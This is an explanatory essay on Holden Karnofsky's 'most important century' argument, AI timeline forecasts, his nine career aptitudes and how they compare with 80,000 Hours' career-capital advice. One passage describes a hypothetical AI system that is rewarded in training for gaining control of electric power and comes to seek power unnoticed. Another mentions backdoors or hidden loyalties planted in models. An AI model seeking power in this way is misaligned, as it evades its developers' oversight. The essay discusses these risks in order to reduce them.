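# Holden Karnofsky on building skills for decisive moments in AI

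## Why Karnofsky advised people to prepare

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a series of essays arguing that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history. He ended the series by asking readers to put themselves in a better position to help later, because he could not tell them with much confidence what would help now. He based his career advice that year on the same judgement.

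Karnofsky came to AI from charity evaluation. He co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with good evidence behind them, and then Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which takes more risks with its grants. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that he joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025 as a member of its technical staff. His work there centres on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models, and he led the development of its third version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. He is married to Anthropic's president, which is relevant when he writes about AI companies.

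GiveWell and Open Philanthropy developed alongside effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Many of them accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, named after the rough number of hours in a working life, gives career advice to people in the movement. When introducing Karnofsky on a podcast transcribed by Podchaser, the host disclosed that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' biggest supporter.

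### The "most important century"

Karnofsky began his argument in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* by asking what would follow if AI could do all the human work that goes into advancing science and technology. He called such a system, or a group of systems that could do this together, PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. He thought developers might build it with roughly the methods of 2021. They could train some models to write papers, others to judge whether a paper contains new ideas or mistakes, and others to manage the work.

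PASTA would be one kind of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy chose that comparison because the industrial revolution changed human well-being and empowerment far more than the Black Death or the two world wars.

The next step is explosive progress. Karnofsky wrote in *The "most important century" blog post series*, the overview page on his blog Cold Takes, that for most of economic history more resources fed more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. His example starts with eight units of food and eight ideas. Each idea raises output by half, so eight ideas multiply it by 1.5 to the eighth power, or about 25.6. The resulting 205 units of food feed 205 people, who have 205 ideas. This loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra food made the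 same number of people richer without adding to the supply of ideas. PASTA would restore it, because extra resources would fund more AI systems, which would have the ideas. In standard growth models, fully automating innovation sends productivity to infinity. In practice, growth would continue until it hit some physical limit, possibly within this century.

Karnofsky considered the century so important because its outcome could last. He expected an explosion of this kind to bring technologies such as digital people, conscious minds that run as software, and with them a stable civilisation that could fill the galaxy for billions of years. That civilisation might be free of disease and poverty, it might be a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove, or it might be controlled by misaligned AI, meaning systems whose objectives conflict with human ones. In one of Karnofsky's examples, a research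 system receives a positive signal in training whenever its work happens to give it control of more electric power. It comes to seek that power for its own sake, and its developers notice only once it has become strong.

Karnofsky later conceded, in the roadmap to Cold Takes' "Most important century" series, that he could have done more to address how complete the automation has to be and how AI would lock in an outcome for the long run. Both gaps are significant. If a few research tasks still need people, those tasks may hold back everything else and prevent the explosion. If later generations can undo what this one does, the stakes are still large but no longer include the fate of the galaxy.

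### How soon

People in this field use the word timelines for a person's estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. Open Philanthropy had a research team working on them. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, who joined the organisation full-time in 2019 and later led the team, remembered an early summary of its hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Karnofsky drew heavily on its reports. His own forecasts, which Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, set beside the estimates behind them, were these:

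| Basis of the estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| "Biological anchors": when training a model the size of a human brain on very hard tasks becomes affordable | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| "Semi-informative priors": only the years, researchers and computing spent so far without success | 8% | 13% | 20% |
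| Karnofsky's overall forecast | over 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |

Karnofsky gave the most weight to the biological anchors estimate. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, a critical review written for a challenge run by the group Training for Good, found his numbers reasonable given the reports he relied on, though this doesn't show that the reports were right. Karnofsky agreed with sceptics that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, and that no field of experts existed to settle the matter, but he thought it a mistake to wait for one. He compared the situation to a slower COVID-19 pandemic with higher stakes, in which the best available analysis already pointed to something big and every extra year of action was valuable.

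Some current forecasts are far shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a 10 November post from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI is close to PASTA, and in 2021 Karnofsky would say only that PASTA had a "more than" 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

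Their forecast had changed a lot. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The expert panel LEAP, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median date of 2050 for AI that beats top experts at 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost (Lee 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). But such cautious forecasts have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and AI researchers had both underestimated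 progress. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

### Caution and competition

Karnofsky hesitated over what someone who accepts the argument so far should do about it. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, posted on 14 September 2021, he attributed the difficulty to two ways of looking at the problem, which recommend different and sometimes opposite actions.

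In the "caution" frame, the main danger is haste. The worst outcome is misaligned AI, and the next worst, only slightly better, is a race in which rival countries or coalitions, each with AI that can copy itself without limit, try to outgrow or destroy one another. A negotiated settlement would be better, and the best outcome would be enough coordination to delay every irreversible step while people decide together what future they want. People who hold this view will try to build trust between the major powers, discourage governments and investors from investing heavily in AI research, and urge AI labs to think carefully before they publish or scale up their work.

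The "competition" frame is about who develops PASTA first. The government of the first country to do so may make many of the crucial decisions, and so may the people who run the leading lab. Under this frame, it makes sense to push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries and to help labs with wise leaders go faster.

Speeding up a lab whose leaders seem unusually responsible could be among the most useful things a person ever does if the competition view is right, but if the caution view is right, it would intensify a race that makes a catastrophe more likely. Karnofsky named founding a new AI lab as an action whose long-run effect is very hard to judge. His wife, Daniela Amodei, and others had left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic.

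Much of the disagreement is about how hard it is to solve the alignment problem, which is to build powerful AI systems that do not end up pursuing goals of their own. If it is easy, the first developer gets a tool that works, so it matters a great deal who that developer is, but if it is very hard, whoever wins a rushed race probably gets a disaster. Karnofsky pointed on Cold Takes to an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, the people who had thought about the question most. Respondents' estimates of the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future were spread from below 5% to above 95%.

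Karnofsky saw much merit in the caution frame and feared that the competition frame would attract more support than it deserved. He thought people like the idea of helping the good guys win and are too sure who the good guys are. Speeding up a lab is also lucrative and exciting. But he put serious weight on both frames and noted that they can overlap. A cautious person might favour haste now so that one country gains enough of a lead to slow down later.

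He did find some actions that looked good under either frame, including technical research on alignment, research into the open strategic questions, work towards governments with better values and more thoughtful decision-makers, and efforts to spread the relevant ideas and build communities around them. But he wrote that even a trillion dollars sent to the right place would not let everyone relax, because too few people had thought about the problem.

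Spreading ideas is the shakiest item on that list, as a later post on Cold Takes explains. Karnofsky describes telling a friend that AI could be enormously powerful and also dangerous. The friend grasps the part about power, which is easier to understand, and sets out to help the right people build it first. Karnofsky was trying to raise concern but has added another person to the race. Spreading ideas is robustly good only if the warning gets across along with the excitement.

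### What vigilance meant

In *Call to Vigilance*, the last post in the series, also from September 2021, Karnofsky declined to write the usual closing call to action. He did not want readers to rush into doing something, feel that they had done their part, and move on. He described his own mood as "an odd mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance", and compared humanity to passengers on a plane speeding down a runway without knowing why it is going so fast or what comes next.

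His practical suggestions were modest. People could learn more about AI, science and technology more broadly, and the relevant parts of policy and national security. They could move their careers closer to these subjects when a chance came up, and he recommended one of his own posts on careers and 80,000 Hours as guides. They could get to know others with the same concerns, which he believed was one of the biggest reasons people had ended up in high-impact work. He also suggested taking any robustly good action they came across.

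He also asked readers to fill in a form about their skills and interests. His job often involved looking for a particular kind of person to fill a post or lend expertise, and he expected that knowing who was out there would become a major difficulty. In June 2024 he added a note directing readers to a similar, more up-to-date census by 80,000 Hours.

Karnofsky thought that the stakes were very high, that nobody yet knew which actions were right, and that opportunities to help would grow, so it was worth giving something up now to be well placed later. He gave no formula, but a rough one shows what his conclusion depends on. Let *a* be the value of a year of direct work now, meaning a job whose tasks are aimed at the problem. Let *b* be what a year of preparation would add to a person's usefulness once they can apply it, and let *p* be the chance that they get to apply it before the important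 decisions have been made. Preparing is better when *p* × *b* is greater than *a*.

For most readers in 2021, *a* was small, because an action that is as likely to harm as to help has little expected value. It was already larger for anyone able to do good alignment research, so the case for waiting was weaker for them. Karnofsky's forecasts implied that *p* was fairly high. They gave a chance of up to 90% that transformative AI would come after 2036 and a 50% chance that it would come after 2060, which would leave enough time to learn almost any profession.

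Karnofsky's advice assumes that people will have time to use the skills they build, which may turn out to be false. A person who began five years of training in 2021 would have finished in 2026, just before the date when Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher. Someone who begins the same training in December 2026 will finish at the end of 2031, about four years after that date.

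## Nine aptitudes and how to test for them

*Call to Vigilance* sent readers to *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* (Karnofsky, 2021), a post from three months earlier. In it, Karnofsky based his career advice on what he called aptitudes, which are kinds of work that a person can get good at in many jobs and causes and later apply to AI. He contrasted this approach with 80,000 Hours' emphasis on paths, which are planned routes to a particular role on a particular problem. Someone with an aptitude for running organisations can develop it at a software company or a hospital without knowing who will want it in ten years.

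Karnofsky listed nine aptitudes that he thought had fairly high potential to help with the long-run future, and assumed he had missed some.

| Aptitude | The work | Early signs of being on track |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation building | Management, recruiting, fundraising, finance and other skills that most organisations need | Raises, promotions and glowing references from impressive colleagues |
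| Political and bureaucratic | Rising to an influential post in a government or a body such as the World Bank | Quick advancement by the institution's own standards, at a pace the person can sustain |
| Research on core questions | Working out, for example, when transformative AI will arrive or which policies would make human extinction less likely | Steady output that other serious thinkers on the topic find valuable |
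| Communication | Getting well-founded ideas across to a particular audience | Success in an ordinary communications job, or a growing following |
| Entrepreneurship | Founding an organisation that can keep working well after the founder leaves | After a couple of years, reasonable finances, no clear disasters and good recruits |
| Community building | Bringing together people with common goals | Regular attendance, including by some very promising people |
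| Software engineering | Writing software for AI labs or for organisations that do heavy analysis | Raises, promotions and glowing references from impressive colleagues |
| Information security | Protecting information from theft and tampering | Raises, promotions and glowing references from impressive colleagues |
| Academia | Earning a PhD, publishing and aiming for a professorship | Quick advancement by the standards of the field |

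Karnofsky acknowledged that two of the aptitudes, information security and academia, are close to being career paths. For most of the others, he thought it mattered little early in a career whether the employer had anything to do with AI. He especially liked small organisations that are growing, because newcomers there get to try many kinds of work. He thought doing well mattered more at first than believing in the employer's mission, which should count for more once a person's skills had stopped growing quickly. He suggested that people drawn to government consider trying a junior role before committing to graduate school, where they could spend years without learning much about the career.

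He was more discouraging about entrepreneurship. He thought it was probably not time for people to found an organisation unless they had a strong vision for it, and that a successful founder may need more than ten years before they can responsibly step away. One commenter wasn't sure that founders always need such a vision. Charities from the incubator Charity Entrepreneurship seemed to have done better than Karnofsky's rule would predict, perhaps because a good programme can supply the idea and the training.

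### Learning about fit without the scarce job

In 2021 few jobs dealt directly with the long-run future, so applying for them was a poor way for people to find out whether they were suited to the work. Suppose 200 people apply for one post, 100 of them would be good at it, and the employer hires one of those 100. A rejected applicant who had put their chance of being a good fit at 50% should lower it only slightly, to 99 in 199, or 49.7%.

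An ordinary management job is far more informative. If 80% of people with a talent for management win a promotion within two years, and only 20% of people without it do, then a promotion raises the same 50% estimate to 80%, and no promotion lowers it to 20%. The figures are invented, but they show why Karnofsky attached a test to each aptitude. People can take most of these tests in their spare time or in jobs that are fairly easy to find.

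The test for research is the most detailed. Karnofsky thought research was among the hardest aptitudes to succeed at because it takes so much self-direction, and for the same reason he considered working alone a fair test. The person picks a question, such as the chance of a nuclear winter this century, and reasons their way to a view. They then publish the view and their reasoning on a forum and discuss it with whoever responds. The view needn't be original, since writing out even a standard position in detail tends to expose its weak points. Such questions grow as the person works on them. The chance of a nuclear winter, for example, depends on the chance of a nuclear war and how much material each bomb throws into the air, and a beginner may do better to switch to one of these narrower questions.

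Someone on track keeps producing work, which Karnofsky expected to be the hardest milestone for many people. They believe they have made several new and valid points of some importance, and at least several people whose judgement they respect agree. They are getting to know people who could lead them to funding or a job. Karnofsky's "very rough" guess was that someone who is an excellent fit would mostly reach these milestones in a year of full-time work, or in two to three years at one day a week.

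The part-time route adds up to only 0.4 to 0.6 of a working year. Karnofsky thought this could be enough because ideas develop in the background between sessions. He counted from when a person sets time aside, even if they then fail to use it, because getting started is one of the hardest parts of the job. Someone who misses the milestones is probably not an excellent fit, though they may still be a decent one.

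To test an aptitude for communication, one first chooses an audience that one understands better than most longtermists do. Almost any job that involves addressing those people and getting regular feedback will then work, whatever the subject. For a general audience, the job could be in journalism or public relations, and blogging and podcasting also count. Karnofsky thought that two to three years would give a pretty good indication of aptitude. But this test only measures whether people listen. He later described on Cold Takes the risk that a listener takes in the power of AI and misses the danger, so a popular writer could pass the test and still draw more people into the race to build AI.

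Karnofsky found it harder to define success in community building. His main example was a group that meets regularly. After one to three years of full-time or part-time organising, it should have a double-digit number of regular attendees and a handful of very promising people who seem likely to devote much of their careers to the long-run future. The second criterion is harder to check than attendance because it requires predicting what other people will do with their careers, and an enthusiastic organiser is badly placed to do that. For one-off events, he suggested looking at who comes back and who recommends the events to others.

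All these periods are based on Karnofsky's impressions. He offered no data on what people who passed or failed went on to do, so the tests are better used as prompts for an honest review than as pass-fail thresholds.

### Choosing between aptitudes

Karnofsky declined to rank the nine aptitudes. He mainly thought that differences in impact within each aptitude mostly outweigh differences between aptitudes. An outstanding person in any of them probably has enormous expected impact, while someone barely holding on to a job has much less, even if the job sounds important. He did think some aptitudes do more good than others at a given level of success, but he thought any guess he made about which ones would be wild and could soon be out of date.

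Large variation isn't enough to support this conclusion, because people choosing a career can act only on differences they can predict. In an August 2021 interview, Karnofsky doubted that people can usually predict which cause or path will matter most well enough to outweigh the benefit of being very good at something. His argument therefore works only if people can predict how good they will become, which the on-track tests are supposed to let them do.

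He offered two rules of thumb. One is to minimise N, the number of people more in demand than you for a given aptitude. By this rule, someone who could become the 50th most sought-after manager or the 5,000th most sought-after engineer should choose management. But the rule ignores the number of jobs. If there were ten management jobs and 20,000 engineering jobs, that person would have a better chance of finding work as an engineer.

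The other rule is to take one's own feelings seriously. Karnofsky thought that most good careers involve a lot of experimenting and changes of course, and that people learn faster when they follow their curiosity. It also takes a long time to become good enough to be in demand, and people are more likely to last if they enjoy the work. He didn't think, however, that people's instincts usually point to the career they should end up in.

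In the interview he set some limits on this. He would tell almost anyone who wanted a lot of impact to become an AI researcher rather than a basketball player, unless they would barely finish the PhD but be named the best player in the NBA. He also warned against jobs that everybody wants, such as many in entertainment, where employers can treat beginners badly because they are easy to replace.

### Being ready to switch

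Some people will get very good at something and never be offered direct work. Karnofsky thought they could still do a lot. They can introduce people they know to the ideas, and improve the community's events by attending and by complaining when something puts them off. They can donate, or invest the money until they find something they are excited to fund. He also mentioned raising children, a little awkwardly. Finally, they can be prepared to change jobs if an opportunity comes up.

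This preparation is hard. A successful person who switches late in their career may lose much of their pay, along with status, recognition and comfort. Karnofsky thought they were more likely to manage the switch if they had "reserves" of physical, mental and financial health. In the interview he added that they would probably have to cultivate the right frame of mind deliberately, and would need enough ties to other longtermists not to feel completely lost when they arrived.

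Karnofsky guessed that someone with skills few can match who is truly prepared to switch will often have a higher expected impact through direct work than someone who already has a seemingly top-priority job but isn't performing excellently, sustainably or flexibly.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the mediocre performer contributes one unit of value a year for 20 years, or 20 in total. The excellent outsider would contribute ten units a year in a crucial role, but only for the last five years, or 50 in total. The outsider's expected contribution is larger only if the chance of switching into that role is above 40%. For the switch to happen, the role has to exist, someone has to think of offering it to this person, and the person has to accept after 15 years of getting used to a better salary. If the important decisions come early, the chance falls sharply.

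Karnofsky also compares two different people, one excellent and one mediocre, but a reader has to compare two possible futures of their own. If they would be equally good in either job, the claim gives them no reason to avoid the top-priority one. Karnofsky said in the interview that someone who accepts his view of the century and has two exciting offers should take the one in AI.

### What readers objected to

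Readers raised several serious objections in the comments on *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists*. Linch thought the advice to succeed by conventional standards did not match people's experience. Linch estimated informally that more than 60% of the longtermists they knew with PhDs from top universities regretted finishing the degree, as did more than 80% of those with medical degrees. Linch also questioned whether long specialisation suits crunch time, the period when decisions about advanced AI matter most and must be made quickly.

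Karnofsky replied that he had never meant people should collect the most impressive credentials they could. He was sceptical of advanced degrees by default, except for people confident they wanted a career that required one. He meant something closer to raises, promotions and good relationships at work, which are early signs of fit. Max Daniel, another commenter, withdrew his earlier description of the post's theme as "conventional success". He proposed asking whether you are learning a lot near the edge of your abilities, and whether the people around you can think of anyone better at what you do. He still took Linch's figures as a reason for a little more doubt.

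The figures come from one person's acquaintances. Many of them wanted to do the kind of research for which, as Linch conceded, conventional success is a weaker signal. The figures are decent evidence against taking a long degree by default, but they provide little evidence about whether a promotion predicts later success as a manager.

A second objection was that the list lacks an aptitude for negotiation. The commenter who proposed it included understanding what each side wants, translating between people who talk past each other, and inventing settlements that both can accept. They imagined a well-intentioned AI company in 2050 that makes a breakthrough and could probably build transformative AI with 10 to 100 times its current resources. The nine aptitudes would help the company be well run, well informed and secure, but none centres on how to talk to investors, rival firms and the American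 and Chinese governments, whose interests conflict. The commenter feared that effective altruists undervalue this skill because they like to imagine ideal reasoners who end up agreeing.

Karnofsky liked the suggestion and agreed with most of it. He replied that he had tried to list aptitudes that people can try out early and reliably build a career on, whereas negotiation tends to develop later, as someone rises through an organisation or a government. This is a fair defence of the list as a guide for beginners. But the list can leave out an important skill because a 23-year-old has no easy way to test it, so a reader would be wrong to treat it as an inventory of what AI will require.

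One reader thought the post had probably been "net-negative" for their plans, because it had given them the idea that they could carry on much as before, with a slight focus on a few aptitudes. They now thought it better to work out which skills would help the future go well and then learn those. They accepted that building aptitudes is a sensible, safe policy for a large community, but didn't want it to put off exceptional people who could take bigger risks. They were also suspicious of career advice that recommends roughly what people were already going to do. Karnofsky did not reply to the reader.

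Another commenter, further into their career, gave what amounts to a partial answer, saying that much of what people learn in their first five to ten years has nothing to do with the topic. They learn, for example, how to ask for help so that others say yes, or how to see several ways to approach a problem that once looked impossible. But the commenter warned that learning eventually slows, and suggested moving to a job with more impact when it does.

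People can also use the framework starting from the world's needs. *Reflect on Your Career Aptitudes (Exercise)*, written in 2022 for students and others early in their careers, opens with the question of which problems people must solve to reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. "AI safety" is too broad an answer. Participants then imagine that someone has solved the problem and ask what skills that took. They turn only later to what they are good at now and to low-effort ways to test the skills they want. This corrects the order that the critic complained about, but the exercise allows just ten minutes for the questions about the world, which are the hardest.

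In 2021 Karnofsky could have answered that nobody knew what the world would need, so reasoning backward from those needs would mostly produce false confidence. That answer was reasonable then, but it gets weaker as more of those needs become clear.

### GiveWell and the limits of advice

Karnofsky gave an example from his own life in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. When he was co-founding GiveWell, he said, people told him that anyone who understood the AI situation would be "completely nuts" to work on GiveWell. He thinks this judgement has held up badly, because GiveWell's success benefited AI safety a lot, "or at least according to me it did." The most visible link is his next organisation, Open Philanthropy, which became a big funder of AI safety. He said that some of the organisations Open Philanthropy had funded for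 reasons unrelated to global catastrophes also turned out to be very big wins for reducing those risks.

Karnofsky's case shows that good work outside AI can matter to AI, but not how often it does. It is also a heavily selected example. People interview him about his career because GiveWell succeeded, and they don't ask the founders of failed charities how much their work helped AI safety. The case also doesn't show that he would have achieved less by starting in AI. He argued in 2021 that if he had worked in AI at 23, he wouldn't have been in deep learning, the approach behind today's systems. That is plausible for him, but a 23-year-old now can go straight into deep learning.

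Information security is a fairer test of the framework because the prediction came before the evidence. In 2021 Karnofsky knew of few effective altruists with advanced careers in security. He broadly agreed with a forecast by Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser that, more likely than not, there would be dozens of security jobs focused on global catastrophic risks within ten years. By 2025 the projects he described to 80,000 Hours included security work to stop anyone from planting hidden backdoors or loyalties in AI models during training. Someone who had spent those four years learning security at an ordinary technology company would have been well placed to help. But this example also supports the reader who found the post harmful, because Zabel and Muehlhauser started from what the world would need.

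Karnofsky closed the 2021 post by discouraging people from "taking advice", by which he meant making a radically different decision because of what they think a particular person would want them to do. He was nervous about advising even people he knew well, since an adviser can easily miss something important about a person's character or situation, and more nervous about advising strangers on the internet. In its notes to the August 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours reported that he wanted people to look at their careers through his framework, 80,000 Hours' framework and ideally several others. The warning protects readers from upending their lives because of a stranger's advice, but it also makes it easier for them to change nothing, which is what the critic said had happened.

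## How aptitudes compare with career capital

80,000 Hours' own framework centres on career capital. In *Career capital*, a chapter of the 80,000 Hours guide from May 2026, co-founder Benjamin Todd uses the term for anything that builds up over time and puts a person in a better position to make a difference or find a fulfilling career. He divides it into five components, each of which suggests a question to ask about a possible job.

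| Component | What to ask about a job |
|---|---|
| Skills and knowledge | Will it push me to improve, with plenty of feedback? |
| Connections | Will I meet future collaborators, mentors or people in new fields? |
| Credentials, including reputation and past work | What could I achieve there that would convince later employers? |
| Character | Will the colleagues and incentives make me a better person? |
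| Runway, or how long I could live without an income | How much could I save? |

Todd considers skills the most important component. Character is a newer addition that doesn't appear in an earlier 80,000 Hours article, also titled *Career capital*, which the organisation stopped updating in 2023.

An aptitude is one kind of career capital, as Karnofsky said in the August 2021 interview. His "reserves" for a late change of job also overlap with runway. 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?*, a chapter from the previous edition of the guide, recommends at least six months of runway for security and 12 to 18 months for a major career change. The two frameworks largely agree on what people should accumulate, but differ more on how to choose which skills to build and where to build them.

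80,000 Hours ties that choice to a problem and a path. People first decide which global problems matter most, then ask what those problems most need and how they could supply it soonest. They compare jobs on both immediate impact and the career capital they would gain. In Todd's example of the trade-off, a year of training that makes someone 30% more productive for the next four years is just worth it, because they do the equivalent of 5.2 years' work in five years.

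### General or specialised skills

80,000 Hours has changed its advice on how specialised career capital should be. It used to tell people unsure of their direction to build skills and credentials useful in many jobs. An older edition of its book, 80,000 Hours (2023), lists failing to build such flexible capital as a common mistake.

Some readers took the advice to build career capital too far. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky for 80,000 Hours in 2021, said that people who could already have become AI safety researchers were going into consulting first. The organisation began telling people to go straight into the right long-term job if they could. Karnofsky generally agreed, though he thought someone who loved statistics could still choose it over AI.

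The previous edition of the guide advised beginners to favour transferable skills, other things being equal, because they know least about where they will end up. But it noted that the most impactful jobs often require specialist knowledge. The 2026 chapter favours specialisation more, advising people to get as close as possible to the work they eventually want to do. For prestigious jobs, Todd suggests asking whether you would still want the job if you could never tell anyone you had done it.

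Even so, 80,000 Hours staff said in reply to Karnofsky's 2021 post that they saw more difference of emphasis than disagreement. In 2024, *80,000 Hours new series on building skills* credited the post with partly inspiring its focus on skills, and said that the organisation broadly agreed with it.

### Where a plan starts and how it fails

The difference in emphasis affects the first question an adviser asks. When people told Karnofsky what they wanted to be in ten years, he would set that aside and ask which jobs they were considering now. He then asked what they had enjoyed and been good at, and which of those jobs matched. He thinks most people's best guess about their work in ten years is wrong.

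Wiblin worried that this was too abstract to be useful, since most 80,000 Hours readers want to know which specific job to get. Staff at 80,000 Hours have also argued for starting with the problem, because only a minority of jobs do much to help with the most pressing problems, and people often can't tell what will interest them until they try it.

The two sides are closer on personal fit, meaning how well someone is likely to do in a kind of work compared with others who could do it. Karnofsky gives it more weight than the choice between his nine aptitudes. 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?*, another chapter of the current guide, also recommends almost anything a person might excel at. The previous edition of the guide described someone choosing between consulting and a real chance of becoming a television magician in India. 80,000 Hours favoured magic because the media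 skills and connections gained from it would be rarer among people working on pressing problems.

Wiblin raised the harder case of someone who will never be exceptional at anything but could be good at something important. If they pursue whatever they do best, they may get neither the rewards of excellence nor an important job. Karnofsky replied that his argument still applies to such a person, because being good is better than being okay just as being great is better than being good. He admitted that he hadn't modeled this. His reply is reasonable for a choice among the nine aptitudes, which he had selected for their importance, but weaker for a choice between one of them and an unrelated hobby.

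The two frameworks also help people notice different kinds of failure. In Karnofsky's framework, a poor review or a stalled career suggests that someone should try another aptitude. He thought people get weaker signals from following a career path, because doing well in the first year of a 20-year plan is little evidence of how year 15 will go. But someone can be promoted for a skill that nobody working on AI will ever need. 80,000 Hours' method is better for catching that mistake, because it involves asking people a few steps ahead in the field what would help most over the next year. A person could use both tests, and neither takes much time.

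### One project manager, two plans

Suppose a capable project manager has spent five years at a company that makes booking software for hospitals. They have no background in AI but want to help make it safe.

Under Karnofsky's 2021 framework, someone who manages projects first asks whether they are good at it and still improving. If so, they can stay where they are or move to a small, growing company that will give them more responsibility. Meanwhile, they save money and get to know people who work on AI risk.

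In Karnofsky's example, effective altruist organisations might need no project managers twenty years later, but an AI company might have some odd new job that uses many of the same skills and gives the person a voice in important decisions. But once someone was very good and no longer growing much, he said, he would sound more like 80,000 Hours and tell them to work on AI.

80,000 Hours would have the manager start by asking what work on AI risk lacks. In May 2026, Todd told its podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that many organisations 80,000 Hours had surveyed named operations, including management, hiring and accounting, as one of their biggest shortages. The manager would take a short course on AI, then ask people at these organisations how to become the best candidate within three months. They would also complete a project to show employers, and apply widely. Todd thinks people can make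 this move in a couple of months.

The advice differs most if the manager is still learning quickly. Karnofsky's framework allows them to stay, while 80,000 Hours would have them find out now whether an AI organisation would hire them. 80,000 Hours has the better advice on this point, because applying takes little effort and an offer would tell them what they could otherwise only guess. But if the only AI job on offer is dull, with weak colleagues and little to learn, Karnofsky would have them choose a job elsewhere that helps them grow. And if the manager keeps getting poor reviews, his framework identifies the real problem, which a move to AI wouldn't fix.

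The example of a project manager also suits Karnofsky's argument. Wiblin pointed out that people often need experience and contacts in a field to enter it. Karnofsky accepted this for some kinds of work. He said that an AI policy adviser must learn about AI at some point, whereas some managers can do without that expertise.

### Whether graduates joined too early

Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, thought the effective altruism community was pushing graduates into direct work too soon. In *The career and the community* (2019), he argued that most of them should spend at least their first few years building career capital, usually outside effective altruist organisations, where they would find better mentors, meet more senior people and be freer to take risks. He guessed that a new graduate takes six months to two years to become a net benefit to an employer, after allowing for their salary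 and their supervisor's time. He thought someone who first gained experience elsewhere might be more than ten times as valuable when they joined as they would have been as a new graduate, though he was very unsure of this.

Ngo blamed social pressure as well as bad arguments. The people who gave advice and grants often worked at effective altruist organisations, and younger members wanted to join their circle. Those organisations also encouraged as many people as possible to apply, which made the jobs look more desirable. He concluded that accurate career articles weren't enough, because readers also picked up what the community admired.

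A staff member at 80,000 Hours agreed with Ngo that people should plan over decades and that most high-impact jobs are outside effective altruist organisations. But they thought Ngo was too positive about general training such as consulting, because a think tank offers someone interested in policy nearly as much prestige and also teaches them whether policy suits them. In the organisation's experience, specialised career capital was more often the better choice. They also worried that Ngo's readers would turn down good jobs at effective altruist organisations, and advised graduates to apply to these organisations as well as to other employers.

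Ngo answered that few jobs are as good overall as one at a top think tank, and that new graduates struggle to get such jobs. He also thought the community had fitted its advice too closely to whatever looked important at the time. It had started recommending politics only a few years earlier, and he thought more people would have been ready if it had paid more attention to ordinary career advice before then.

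This last point is a serious problem for specialised capital, which loses much of its value if the list of priorities is wrong. But general capital has a similar weakness. *Should young EAs really focus on career capital?* defines career capital as any resource available for pursuing a career goal. On that definition, people can't tell how much capital a job will give them until they have some idea of the goal. Ngo conceded that many people keep accumulating capital and never use it.

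### How good the evidence is

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to confident advice about whether to build career capital first or start direct work at once. They argued that the evidence doesn't settle the question, and that experienced people rely instead on anecdotes and flattering explanations of their own careers. They warned that such advice could lead someone to pass up a good opportunity that suits their circumstances. A commenter replied that they knew of no clear cases of this harm and that the post would have been better with examples. In their experience, people were reluctant to give general advice at all.

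The critic is largely right about the evidence. Karnofsky said in 2021 that it is hard to have justified empirical beliefs about career choice. He had mostly looked at people he thought were doing great things and asked how they got there, a method that leaves out people who took the same paths and failed.

80,000 Hours has better data, but on a different question. Todd cites a large American study in which average earnings rise by about 127% between the ages of 25 and 55. If pay is a fair measure of productivity, this suggests that people become more productive with experience. It doesn't show where they should get that experience, since someone who starts in AI safety at 22 will also have 23 years of it at 45.

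The evidence that skills carry over into AI safety comes mainly from individual careers. Daniel Ziegler left college knowing how to code and asked Dario Amodei, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, how to enter the field. He spent six weeks studying with a housemate, reading 20 to 30 key papers and practising the main algorithms, and then got a job on OpenAI's safety team. His coding skill carried over, and he needed only weeks to add the specialist knowledge. But Ziegler had chosen not to take an ordinary software job first, so his story also supports going straight into the field.

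Karnofsky offered another example in his wife, Daniela Amodei, who learned to manage people at technology companies before moving into AI. He also knew biologists and physicists who had quickly become excellent AI scientists. These cases show that the move is possible, but not how often it works, because nobody has counted the people who tried it and failed. Employers may well be short of managers, as they reported in the survey, but that doesn't show that managers from other industries do the job as well as people who know the field. Testing that would require comparing the two groups after they were hired, and neither Karnofsky nor Todd cites such a comparison.

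### Skills that keep their value

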